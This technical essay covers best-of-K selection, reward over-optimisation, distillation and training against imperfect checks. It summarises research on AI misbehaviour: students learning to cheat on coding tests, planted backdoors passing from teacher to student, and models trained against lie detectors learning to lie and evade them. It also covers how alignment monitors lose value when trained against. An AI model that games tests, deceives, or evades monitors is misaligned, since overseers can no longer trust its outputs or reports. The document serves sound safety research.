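The theorem does hold for best-of-K selection if true quality switches between rising and falling at most once along the scorer's ranking. More generally, the average true quality of the selected output can't change direction more often as K grows than true quality does along the ranking. A scorer with one bad region at the top therefore gives at most one peak. A scorer with several good and bad regions could give several peaks, and a curve measured up to K = 64 wouldn't show the effect of regions that only matter at K = 1,000.

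### Softer selection and HedgeTune

Two variants of best-of-K selection make the selection pressure easier to adjust. One of them, soft best-of-K, draws K drafts and picks one at random, weighting each by e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-K selection. For example, if three drafts score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and λ = 5, their chances of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%. As with ordinary best-of-K selection, a fault can't become more than K times as likely as in a single draft.

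Khalaf and colleagues introduced the other variant, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and uses the result as K. This lets the average K take any value above 1, such as 2.5. An output can become at most μ + 1 times as likely as it was under the teacher.

They prefer Best-of-Poisson because it comes very close to the best possible trade-off between score and KL divergence. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, it needs at most 0.007 nats more than an ideal KL-penalised model with the same average score. Plain best-of-K selection is nearly as good, needing about 0.02 nats more than the ideal at K = 2 to 4 and only 0.002 more at K = 16. Spreading scores evenly means replacing them with their percentiles, so the comparison doesn't apply to a model trained with a KL penalty on the raw scores.

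HedgeTune, from the same paper, sets K, λ or μ. It starts from a set of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles. For best-of-K selection, it then looks for the K at which

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1+K\ln u)\,u^{K-1}\,du=0$$

where q(u) is the true quality at percentile u. The integral measures how average true quality responds to a small increase in K. The factor 1 + K ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/K) and positive above it, because a larger K takes probability from lower-ranked outputs and gives it to higher-ranked ones. At K = 12, the dividing line is the 92nd percentile. When the gains and losses cancel out, a larger K no longer helps. In the example with quality proportional to u^12(1 − u), this happens at K = 12.5.

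HedgeTune needs true scores for its one-time calibration. The paper suggests getting them from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If the judge overrates confident nonsense as the scorer does, HedgeTune will choose a K that maximizes the judge's scores rather than the true quality of the answers.

The integral is also zero at a minimum, so in the "reward grokking" case, solving the equation would find the worst K. Plotting the whole curve with the estimator above is safer and needs the same true scores. For soft best-of-K, the paper's theorem doesn't guarantee a single peak in λ, and the calculation can be numerically unstable.

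In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They treated a reward model's scores as the truth and built a proxy that matched them except at the top, where it reversed the order. When only the top 5% was reversed, soft best-of-K with a tuned λ did about 10% better than plain best-of-K once K reached about 50. A set of 50 drafts includes at least one from that top 5% about 92% of the time, so a fault in a small part of the ranking affects nearly every selection.

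Their second experiment used trained scorers instead of an artificial fault. They evaluated selection on 800 prompts, each with 12,600 answers from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores. The proxy scorers had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, either with correct labels or with a quarter of the labels wrong.

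In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as K grew, and this pattern was more pronounced with wrong labels and fewer comparisons. In other runs, quality fell from the start, and in others still it stayed flat or fell before rising suddenly at a large K. Tuned soft selection reached the same peak as the best plain K and then stayed nearly level. Soft selection is therefore useful for someone who has to keep K large, but a developer who is free to choose K can reach the same quality with fewer drafts.

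*From Curiosity to Caution* also describes the improvement over plain best-of-K selection as limited. It suggests that a KL penalty adds little because best-of-K selection already keeps KL divergence low unless K is enormous.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar drafts

Another approach changes the scores instead of K. *From Curiosity to Caution* reverses a technique called curiosity, which rewards a learning system for visiting situations it can't yet predict. The paper's method, caution, penalises drafts that look unfamiliar.

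The team takes the scorer's internal activations at one layer and trains a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce them. The predictor trains only on ordinary drafts from the teacher, so it should do well on typical drafts and badly on strange ones. At selection time, each draft loses points in proportion to the predictor's squared error:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\text{proxy score}-\lambda\times\text{prediction error}$$

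This requires prompts, unlabelled drafts and access to the scorer's activations, so it won't work with a scorer available only through an online service. Training the predictor requires no human judgements, though choosing λ well requires some known answers. The extra computation for each draft is comparable to scoring it again.

The team trained the predictor on GSM8K alone and tested it on three sets of tasks, including MATH-500, which has harder math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best K and at K = 512.

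| Task | Scorer alone: best K | K = 512 | Scorer with caution: best K | K = 512 | Familiarity alone: best K | K = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised peak accuracy by about three points. Accuracy with caution still fell 1.5 points after the peak in the paper's figures, although the paper describes it as improving steadily with K.

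On the other two tasks, caution reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Choosing the most familiar draft and ignoring the scorer worked better than combining familiarity with the score. The scorer evidently made the choices worse on these tasks, and no one could have known this without checking some answers.

Two examples in the paper show how the penalty changes rankings. For a problem about three people's laundry, the scorer ranked a long answer first out of 1,000, although it mixed up two of the people and reached the wrong total. The penalty moved it down to 996th. For a problem about rodents in a pet shop, the penalty moved a short, correct answer from 976th to first. The long answer also ignored the required format, so some of the improvement may come from the predictor favoring answers in the usual format.

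Larger predictors reproduced the activations with about half the error but gave lower peak accuracy, because they had also become good at predicting strange drafts. Replacing the scorer's activations with those of a random network also worked poorly. Even at the best setting, accuracy on GSM8K at K = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution.

The chi-squared remedy penalises every large departure from the teacher, whereas caution penalises only drafts that look unusual to this particular scorer. The paper presents this as an advantage, and proves in a simplified linear model that caution beats plain best-of-K. But the proof assumes that the scorer's errors lie entirely in unfamiliar directions. If 30% of the teacher's drafts wrongly blame dry air for stale bread, that explanation is familiar, so the predictor gives no reason to mark it down. Caution could also penalise an unusually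 good explanation for being unlike the rest.

### Several scorers, or one trained to be pessimistic

A developer can also train several scorers and combine their scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. The scorers in such an ensemble make partly different mistakes, so when one overrates a draft, the others may not. The ensemble needs no extra labels if all the scorers learn from the same comparisons, but it multiplies the compute needed for training and scoring.

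Averaging removes only the errors that the scorers don't share. If m scorers each have errors with a variance of 1, and any two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their scores has an error variance of

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

With ρ = 0.5, five scorers reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.5. In the earlier example with normal quality and errors, the best of sixteen drafts was 1.25 points better than average with a single scorer. Five scorers raise this to 1.40, and an unlimited number would raise it to 1.44. A perfect scorer would give 1.77.

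Taking the lowest score doesn't solve this either. If the labellers tended to prefer long answers, every scorer will have learned to score them highly, and even the lowest score for a rambling answer will be high. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, Eisenstein and colleagues showed in 2023 that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but don't eliminate it. *From Curiosity to Caution* also argues that ensembles are impractical because training one good scorer can cost about as much as training the language model, so most organisations have only one per domain.

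A single scorer can instead learn to distrust its own favourites. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and train it further. At each step, the current scorer picks the best of K drafts for a batch of prompts. Training then adjusts the scorer r to reduce

$$E[r(\text{winner})]-E[r(\text{reference output})]+\beta L(r)$$

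The reference outputs come from a fixed model, usually one trained to imitate the answers in the comparison data. L(r) is the scorer's error in predicting the original comparisons, and β sets how much that error counts. The first two terms lower the score of the outputs that currently win, and the last keeps the scorer consistent with what people preferred.

Suppose a bread answer wins because of a phrase that no labeller judged. Lowering its score does not increase L(r), so its score falls until another draft wins. A draft that wins for a reason the comparisons support keeps more of its score, because lowering it would make the scorer's predictions worse.

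On summaries of Reddit posts, this training raised the win rate of best-of-K selection against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also prove that, under standard assumptions, selection with the pessimistic scorer does about as well as selection with any other scorer whose winners the comparison data cover. The method requires more drafts and more training, but no new human labels.

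If no comparison covers an excellent kind of answer, the scorer may mark it down along with the tricks. If labellers preferred a convincing mistake, L(r) will keep its score high. Also, training can correct only the winners that appear in it. A one-in-a-thousand trick may win often enough for the scorer to learn from it, but a one-in-a-million fault would probably never appear.

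## What happens when a student is trained on the selected outputs?

Choosing the best of K drafts takes about K times as much compute as writing one, each time a user asks a question. A developer can instead do the selection once, in advance. The frozen teacher writes K drafts for each prompt in a training set, the scorer picks one per prompt, and a student learns to imitate the selected drafts. After this single round of training, the student answers each new question with one draft, and nothing it writes goes back to the scorer.

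This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Some versions keep the single highest-scoring draft, and others keep every draft that passes a check, such as a correct final answer. Training adjusts the student π to reduce its average surprise at the winners:

$$E_{y \sim \text{winners}}[-\ln \pi(y)]$$

Sessa and colleagues show that training a student on the selected outputs minimises the KL divergence of the best-of-K distribution from the student's. A student that reached the minimum would write best-of-K answers while generating only one draft for each.

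However, the loss is large if the student rarely writes something that often wins, but small if the student also writes things that almost never win. Suppose the winners are split evenly between two good explanations of why bread goes stale, and a bad third explanation wins one time in a million. A student that gives the bad explanation 10% of the time, and the good ones 45% each, has a loss only 0.105 nats above the minimum. The KL divergence in the other direction, from the student's drafts to the winners, is about 1.06 nats, ten times as much.

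### Best-of-N Distillation

Best-of-N Distillation, or BOND, uses both directions. It starts from an exact formula for how often each output wins, which allows for repeated drafts:

$$\pi_K(y)=\pi_0(y)\;p_{\le}^{\,K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\frac{p_<}{p_{\le}}\right)^{i-1}$$

Here π₀(y) is the teacher's probability of writing y, p_< is the chance that a random teacher draft scores lower than y, and p_≤ is the chance that it scores no higher. In the earlier case of two equally likely answers and K = 2, the better answer has p_< = 0.5 and p_≤ = 1. The sum is 1.5, so the better answer is selected 75% of the time, as before. The sum can never exceed K, which is the same limit on the density ratio we saw earlier.

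BOND then trains the student to reduce a weighted average of the two divergences:

$$(1-\beta)\,\text{KL}(\pi_K\,\|\,\pi)+\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_K)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. For the second, the student generates its own drafts, and the scorer ranks each against fresh drafts from the teacher (16 per prompt in the experiments). The resulting update is KL-penalised reinforcement learning with the rank-based reward described earlier. When Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summaries, an equal mix of the two terms kept both divergences low. The student's summaries ranked about as high as with the second term alone, and higher than with fine-tuning on the winners alone.

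BOND already departs from the simple procedure, because the scorer rates the student's drafts during training. But the target stays fixed, and a student that matched it exactly would make no output more than K times as likely as the teacher did.

The iterative version of BOND takes winners and rankings from a reference model called the anchor, which begins as a copy of the teacher. In the experiments, the current student replaced the anchor every 1,000 training steps, which changed the training target. Each replacement starts another round of the iterated selection described earlier, so the limit of K times no longer holds for the whole process. Sessa and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a large K in advance, but someone still has to decide when to stop replacing the anchor, and that decision now sets the selection pressure.

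### The limit covers the data, not the student

Even if the teacher stays frozen and selection happens only once, the Kp limit on a rare fault applies only to the selected outputs in the training set. No similar inequality limits how often the student produces the fault, which depends on what it learns from those outputs.

This matters for habits that spread between prompts, like the earlier example of opening with what scientists agree on. Suppose the teacher writes "scientists agree" in 20% of its answers about food, but in only one in a million answers about medicine doses, where false confidence could hurt someone. Suppose also that the scorer gives higher scores to answers that contain the phrase. At K = 16, up to 97% of the winning food answers will contain it. If all the training prompts are about food, a student can fit these winners just as well by using the phrase everywhere as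 by using it only for food. It would then use the phrase in nearly every answer about doses, almost a million times as often as the teacher. Best-of-16 selection from the teacher's answers to dose questions could raise the rate to at most 16 in a million.

Adding dose questions to the training set would help, because the selected answers to them would almost never contain the phrase. But a developer can't include every kind of question users will ask.

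Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from Betley and colleagues. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes became broadly misaligned, and models trained on outdated bird names sometimes behaved as if they were living in an earlier century. Neither experiment involved best-of-K selection, but training a student on the selected outputs is the same kind of fine-tuning.

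A trained student also writes only one draft, which goes to the reader without being scored, whereas in best-of-K selection at answer time the scorer rates every draft and may reject a bad one.

### A frozen teacher and a frozen dataset

A developer who keeps the teacher frozen may also freeze the dataset by collecting the winning outputs once and training the student on them repeatedly. This causes a separate problem, because the dataset is only a sample of what the teacher can produce.

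*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studied teacher hacking with three models. An oracle with 3 billion parameters stood in for the truth. The teacher and the student, which had between 77 million and 800 million parameters, both first learned from a limited set of the oracle's outputs. The student then learned from the teacher on a much larger set of prompts. For news summaries, the first stage used 25,000 prompts and the second 200,000. On new prompts, the team could then measure both the student's distance from the teacher, which training is meant to reduce, and its distance from the oracle, which is what matters.

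When the student trained for 50 passes over a fixed dataset, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but after first getting closer to the oracle, it moved away from it. Tiapkin and colleagues call this teacher hacking, because the student matches the teacher better by copying its imperfections. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student also gets worse at matching the teacher on new prompts. The two are not always easy to distinguish. In some runs the distance to the teacher only levelled off, and when the largest teacher trained the smallest student, that distance rose slightly, which the team attributed to ordinary overfitting.

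The harm disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new outputs for every pass. It also didn't appear in the first one to three passes through the fixed dataset, so a developer who trains only briefly may never meet it. Variety seems to be the important factor:

- When the team kept the number of outputs the same but used a half or a fifth of the prompts, teacher hacking got worse on summaries and instructions. On translation it made almost no difference.
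- Two or three outputs for every prompt, instead of one, reduced the harm.
- When the student wrote 10% of the training outputs afresh, the distance to the oracle levelled off instead of rising. At 50%, the harm was gone.

A warning sign of teacher hacking was also visible without an oracle. With fresh outputs, the student's distance to the teacher fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, but with the fixed dataset it deviated from that line as teacher hacking set in.

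These results come from small, fairly old models, and the experiment had no selection step. The student also learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word, which carry much more information than a file of winning texts. The results support using fresh outputs and varied prompts but don't show how many passes through a file of best-of-K winners are safe.

They also don't support iterated selection. In this experiment, the student could safely write its own training outputs because a teacher that didn't change corrected them word by word. If a scorer instead selects from the student's drafts, training on the selected drafts changes the next set of candidates.

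| Where the winners come from | Most that a fault can gain in the data | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One file of teacher drafts, reused on every pass | K times | The student learns accidents of the file |
| New teacher drafts on every pass | K times | Cost |
| New drafts from the latest student on every pass | Up to K times more on each pass | The scorer's mistakes build up |

Sampling new teacher drafts doesn't add selection pressure, because every set of winners comes from the same best-of-K distribution. But it takes a lot of compute. With 200,000 prompts and K = 16, one set of winners requires 3.2 million drafts, and 50 sets require 160 million.

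A fixed file has the advantage that people can inspect it before training starts, and *Countdown-Code* recommends this where feasible. Removing the cheating examples requires an exact test for cheating, but the developer runs it once, offline, whereas a penalty during reinforcement learning needs a detector that runs throughout.

### Traits that pass through a filter

Inspecting the outputs can catch a fault only if it shows in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they named subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that contain no visible sign of it. Nief and colleagues describe that study's design and repeat much of it.

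Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discarded any output that contained anything else. They trained a student on the remaining lists. The student started from the same model as the teacher but never saw the instruction about cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes named cats. They found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's online service, but for only four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

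The bound Kp gives no protection here because it concerns a fault that a given draft either has or lacks, with a small probability p of having it. The teacher's preference for cats appears only as a slight shift in which digits it writes across thousands of lists. A scorer that judges the lists one at a time therefore has no fault to penalize, and discarding individual lists doesn't remove the preference.

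Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on to them. A setting called the rank determines how much the add-on can learn. When the teacher had a preference for wolves, the results for Qwen depended heavily on the rank. Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, and afterwards in 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, removed the effect.

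The effect also depended on Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, which was present during the student's training. Without it at test time, the 50.4% fell to 12.9%. When the team switched off the add-on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt, most of the effect disappeared for cats and eagles. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

This is a good reason not to treat subliminal learning as a general law, but it's less reassuring for a particular developer. The effect was usually strongest with LoRA and with the same system prompt in training and in use. LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services, and many products keep the same system prompt. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested with a prompt naming ChatGPT instead of Qwen, the wolf figure reached 97.9%. They can't explain the strong results from OpenAI's service, because OpenAI doesn't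 publish how it fine-tunes.

Later work has extended the finding. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces passed between models of 2 to 7 billion parameters through an unrelated task involving images and numbers. Transfer was stronger with more training data from the teacher, and students also picked up some of the teacher's phrasing habits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) treats the effect as one of several forms of covert influence. In its experiments, students of a teacher that preferred owls mentioned owls when answering everyday questions.

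A student can also learn a dangerous hidden trait. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a teacher with a planted backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. A clean student learned the backdoor from this teacher while getting better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attack needed both a compromised teacher and prompts containing the trigger, and the survey warns against treating it as evidence that backdoors arise by themselves.

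In the simplest form of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the student starts as a copy of the frozen teacher and both use the same prompt, so the teacher has no hidden trait to pass on that the student lacks. The risk of passing one on arises when the teacher has had instructions or training that the student hasn't.

### Correct answers that taught cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), an extra instruction to the teacher was enough for students to learn to cheat from examples that didn't cheat. The teacher, GPT-4o-mini, received small programming problems together with their tests. One of the tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating some inputs as special cases, which the experimenters counted as cheating. They told the teacher to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time.

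They then drew ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones and removed any remaining cheats. This left 146 examples, many of which they read themselves. Each contained the teacher's reasoning followed by an honest program. They took out the instruction to cheat, then trained the student, another copy of GPT-4o-mini, on these examples. On new problems of the same kind, the student cheated significantly more often than the original model. A student trained on the same examples with the instruction left in cheated less.

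The most likely explanation is the reasoning in the training examples. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the teacher had to write a program that returns the smallest of three numbers. It considered a workaround for the faulty test, decided to write the correct logic first, and produced an honest program. Examples were selected only on the program, so the reasoning about the workaround stayed in the training data.

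This was one-shot selection from a frozen teacher with a nearly perfect check, and training on the selected outputs still made the student worse. The limit of K times held, but only relative to the teacher with the instruction to cheat. Suppose half of the drafts talk about passing tests with that instruction, and one in 200 do without it. Even if the selection ignores such talk, it will be a hundred times as common in the training data as it would be under the prompt the student gets.

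One reader of the post suspected that some cheats had slipped past the language model that judged the programs. The experimenters had found two or three by hand and removed them, and they had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. Another reader suggested that the filter had removed the problems where cheating came most naturally, leaving those where the teacher could only talk about cheating. But with ten drafts per problem, an honest solution often turned up even where cheating was common.

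A third objection, that the post's comparison makes the honest examples look worse than they were, seems right. According to the post, training on honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all cheated. But the ordinary training kept the instruction, which teaches the student to cheat when told to.

Subliminal learning may explain part of the result, but probably not all of it. When the experimenters trained other models on the same honest examples, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. Subliminal transfer shouldn't work well between different models, yet every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. The most useful missing test is to train on the programs without the reasoning, which one commenter guessed would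 remove most of the effect. The experimenters don't think this process explains why today's leading models cheat. Their result comes from one small task, but it shows that a check on final answers can leave a harmful tendency in the data.

### A teacher that has already trained against the scorer

Extra training is the other way a teacher can come to differ from the student, and it is very common. Many developers take their drafts from a model that has been through reinforcement learning, because it writes better ones, and keep it frozen while they select. If its earlier training used the same scorer, that training has already made the mistakes that the scorer rates too highly more common, and freezing the model doesn't undo this.

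Suppose the original model wrote a certain trick once in a million drafts, and reinforcement learning against the scorer has raised that rate to 5%. If the scorer still ranks drafts with the trick first, the best of 4 drafts now contains it 19% of the time, and the best of 16 contains it 56% of the time. The bound Kp offers little protection when the trick is this common. If the trick has spread to every draft, the selected draft will contain it whatever the scorer and K.

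*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report from Tencent on a model that interprets images for robots and other physical tasks, describes a pipeline of this kind. The team first trained a model by reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. That model then became the frozen teacher. It wrote four attempts at each question, and the team filtered them in three ways:

1. The final answer had to reach a set score under the same reward as in the reinforcement learning.
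2. A language model judged whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on the image.
3. The team favoured questions on which the surviving attempts agreed.

About a million examples remained. The student was an earlier version of the teacher, from before any of the fine-tuning. The team chose it to avoid the narrow range of outputs that the teacher had acquired by the end of its reinforcement learning. They ran the cycle only once.

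For many tasks the reward is calculated by comparing the output with a correct answer, such as a box drawn around an object with the correct box, or a count with the correct count. The strongest argument for this pipeline is that this reward, its most important check, is hard to fool. An output can't score well on a counting task without giving the right number, so the teacher's earlier training does much less harm here than it would with a learned scorer.

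However, the calculation covers only the final answer. On a question with four options, a model that guesses blindly will get at least one of four attempts right 68% of the time. The agreement check catches most of these lucky guesses, since four blind guesses all agree only one time in 64. But it wouldn't catch a shortcut learned through reinforcement learning, such as always choosing the object nearest the camera, because the attempts would agree every time and often be right. Only the language model that reads the reasoning could reject those attempts, and it is a learned scorer that makes its own errors.

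Even an exact rule can accept hedged answers. For questions about direction, an answer passes if it includes a correct direction and doesn't include the opposite of one. If the correct answer is "left", then "left and forward" also passes. With four possible directions, a random guess of one direction passes a quarter of the time, but a random guess of two neighbouring directions passes half the time. If a model learned to hedge this way during reinforcement learning, the filter wouldn't remove those answers, because it applies the same rule.

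Answers to open-ended questions can't be checked by calculation, so a language model grades them during both reinforcement learning and filtering. If the trained model learned phrasing that fools the grader during reinforcement learning, that phrasing would also pass the filter.

Starting the student from an earlier version keeps it from inheriting the teacher's weights, but all million examples still come from the teacher. The two models share an origin, and the teacher has had training that the student lacks. Hidden traits might pass between models under these conditions. After this step, the team applied a second stage of reinforcement learning with the same family of rewards, so the limit on one-shot selection does not cover the finished model. Tencent reports that the finished model came first on 19 of 38 benchmarks among models of similar size, but that result reflects the whole pipeline,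 not just the selection step.

A developer in this position can select with a scorer that the teacher never trained against, or draw the candidates from a version of the model that predates the reinforcement learning. It also helps to read the teacher's drafts before selection, because a common trick is much easier to find than a rare one. If a trick appears in 5% of drafts, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing it at least once, though the reader still has to recognise it.

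## Why can a weak test be useful for selecting but not for training?

A test that makes many mistakes can still improve a choice among things that already exist, but it may become worthless once a developer trains on it. Matt MacDermott argued this in 2025 about whole models, not single outputs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay on the wider dispute, summarises the argument. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.)

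Suppose a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend, but only one idea in ten works. There is also a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trains a thousand models, each with an idea picked at random, the results should look like this:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
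| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})=\frac{0.1\times 0.9}{0.1\times 0.9+0.9\times 0.1}=0.5$$

A developer who trains one model at a time and keeps the first that passes therefore has a 50% chance of getting an aligned model, up from 10%. Finding a model that passes takes between five and six attempts on average.

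The developer could instead train the models with a penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change to any misaligned model that fails will produce a misaligned model that passes. Training consists of small changes that reduce the penalty, so it would probably turn the 810 failures into misaligned models that pass. In that case, all thousand models would pass, but only 100 would be aligned.

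The 50% figure for selection follows from the set-up, but the 10% figure for training is a guess about how training behaves, as MacDermott admits. Suppose training makes a fraction g of the 810 failures truly aligned and teaches the others only to pass. The number of aligned models is then 100 + 810g. To do as well as selection, training must bring this number to 500, which means making about 49% of the models it penalises truly aligned.

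### Candidates that don't know the test

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Both test candidates by asking them to translate the same sentence. Alice stops strangers in the street, and the first who can translate it really does speak French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to walk past translates it with a chatbot and takes the money.

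Bayes' rule applies in both cases, but the numbers that go into it differ. The 10% pass rate describes misaligned models that nobody produced with the test in mind. If the developer's methods start to take account of the test, that rate goes up and a pass means less:

| Misaligned models that pass | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

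In the last row, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, so the test provides no information.

### From whole models to drafts

A frozen teacher normally writes its drafts without regard to the test. Suppose one in ten of its answers about bread is correct, and a quick check passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. A system draws sixteen drafts and returns one at random from those that pass, or any draft if none do. At least one draft passes 96% of the time, and the reader gets a correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 10% without the test.

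The argument is easier to apply to drafts than to models. Someone can grade a few hundred drafts by hand and measure how often good and bad ones pass the test, but no developer has hundreds of finished models whose alignment is already known. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which a draft can't do because its text is fixed.

But the analogy is weaker for best-of-K selection, which usually keeps the highest-scoring draft. The 90% and 10% are averages over everything above the pass mark and don't describe the top of the ranking. If a few wrong answers get the highest scores of all, they win more often as K grows, as in the rare-trick example. If the choice is instead made at random from the drafts that pass, the chance of a correct answer is 50% at any K, provided at least one draft passes. A crude check is therefore safer as a pass mark than as a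 ranking.

If the teacher was trained against the same check before it was frozen, its wrong answers can still pass far more than 10% of the time. A prompt that describes the checker's criteria can have the same effect.

If a student learns to imitate the passing drafts perfectly, all of its answers will pass the check, but only half will be correct. Another round of selection would need a different check to improve them further, because this one passes all the remaining wrong answers.

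### Low base rates and repeated retries

One objection is that fewer than one in ten real alignment ideas may work, and real tests may be much weaker. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99, or about a 2% chance. MacDermott accepts this and says the outlook is bleak in that case, though several fairly good tests could together be as informative as one very good test if their errors were independent.

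Suppose a test passes 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned ones. A model that passes seven independent tests of this strength has a 56% chance of being aligned, but only about one model in 270 passes all seven. Drawing 270 drafts takes little compute, while training 270 large models is infeasible.

The tests' errors also have to be independent. If 5% of misaligned models have a fault that none of the tests can detect, no number of tests can raise the chance of alignment above 17%.

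Retrying doesn't weaken the test if each idea has an independent 10% chance of working. In practice, most of the ideas will come from one group of people with similar beliefs, so the ideas may tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fifth of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. After ten failures, it is much more likely that none of the ideas work, so a model that then passes has only a 19% chance of being aligned.

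Developers also look at why a model failed and change the next attempt, and some of those changes will help a model pass without making it better. MacDermott concedes that machine-learning practice works partly this way, because people use validation scores (results on data kept out of training) to decide what to try next. This can overfit to the validation data, but in practice the problem is much smaller than with training data. Developers learn only a little about the test from each retry, whereas training can adjust every weight in response to it thousands of times.

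Even blind retrying increases the risk of releasing a misaligned model. In the original example, a developer who trains one model and gives up if it fails has a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned model, while one who keeps going until a model passes has a 50% chance. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* makes a similar point about training. It first assumes that training simply removes the misaligned models that a monitor can catch. That raises the chance of an aligned model, but also the chance of a misaligned one that the monitor can't catch. On this assumption, the post concludes that developers should almost never train against such monitors. It then considers whether training might generalise better than a filter.

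A system that selects among drafts can easily decline to answer. If none of the sixteen answers about bread passes the test, the system can reply "I don't know."

### An experiment with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, examined what happens when an imperfect check influences training. They built about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicts those facts. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

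The lie detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and was trained on 5% of the examples, with correct labels. A simulated labeller then compared the two answers in each remaining example, giving 1 point to a truthful answer, 2 to a lie the detector missed and −1 to a lie it caught. These scores represent raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it and they look more closely. Under the preference formula given earlier, the labeller prefers a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a caught lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for caught lies, which would fit a score of −2.) The detector had no other role in the training.

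Cundy and Gleave used the resulting comparisons in two ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learned from the fixed pairs of answers without writing any of its own. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, they first trained a reward model on the same comparisons. The language model then wrote eight new answers per question and became more likely to write those that the reward model scored higher. GPT-4o judged which of the final models' answers were lies.

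When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, GRPO produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. DPO kept the rate below 25% for realistic detectors. Three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions, show the range:

| Training | Lies the detector caught | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fresh outputs | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO, fresh outputs | 95% | 8% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

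Before this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers. At one setting, the detector caught about 70% of lies and wrongly flagged one truthful answer in a thousand. If it did as well on Llama's own answers, throwing away the flagged ones would cut the share of lies to about 8%. Training with GRPO on the verdicts of an only slightly weaker detector produced mostly lies.

That comparison is a little unfair to training, because the simulated labellers liked lies, so the detector had to counter an incentive to deceive that is absent from MacDermott's example. Still, DPO used the same comparisons and did far better. Cundy and Gleave suggest that GRPO gave the model direct feedback on which of its own answers got a high reward, whereas DPO had only one pair of answers per question to learn from.

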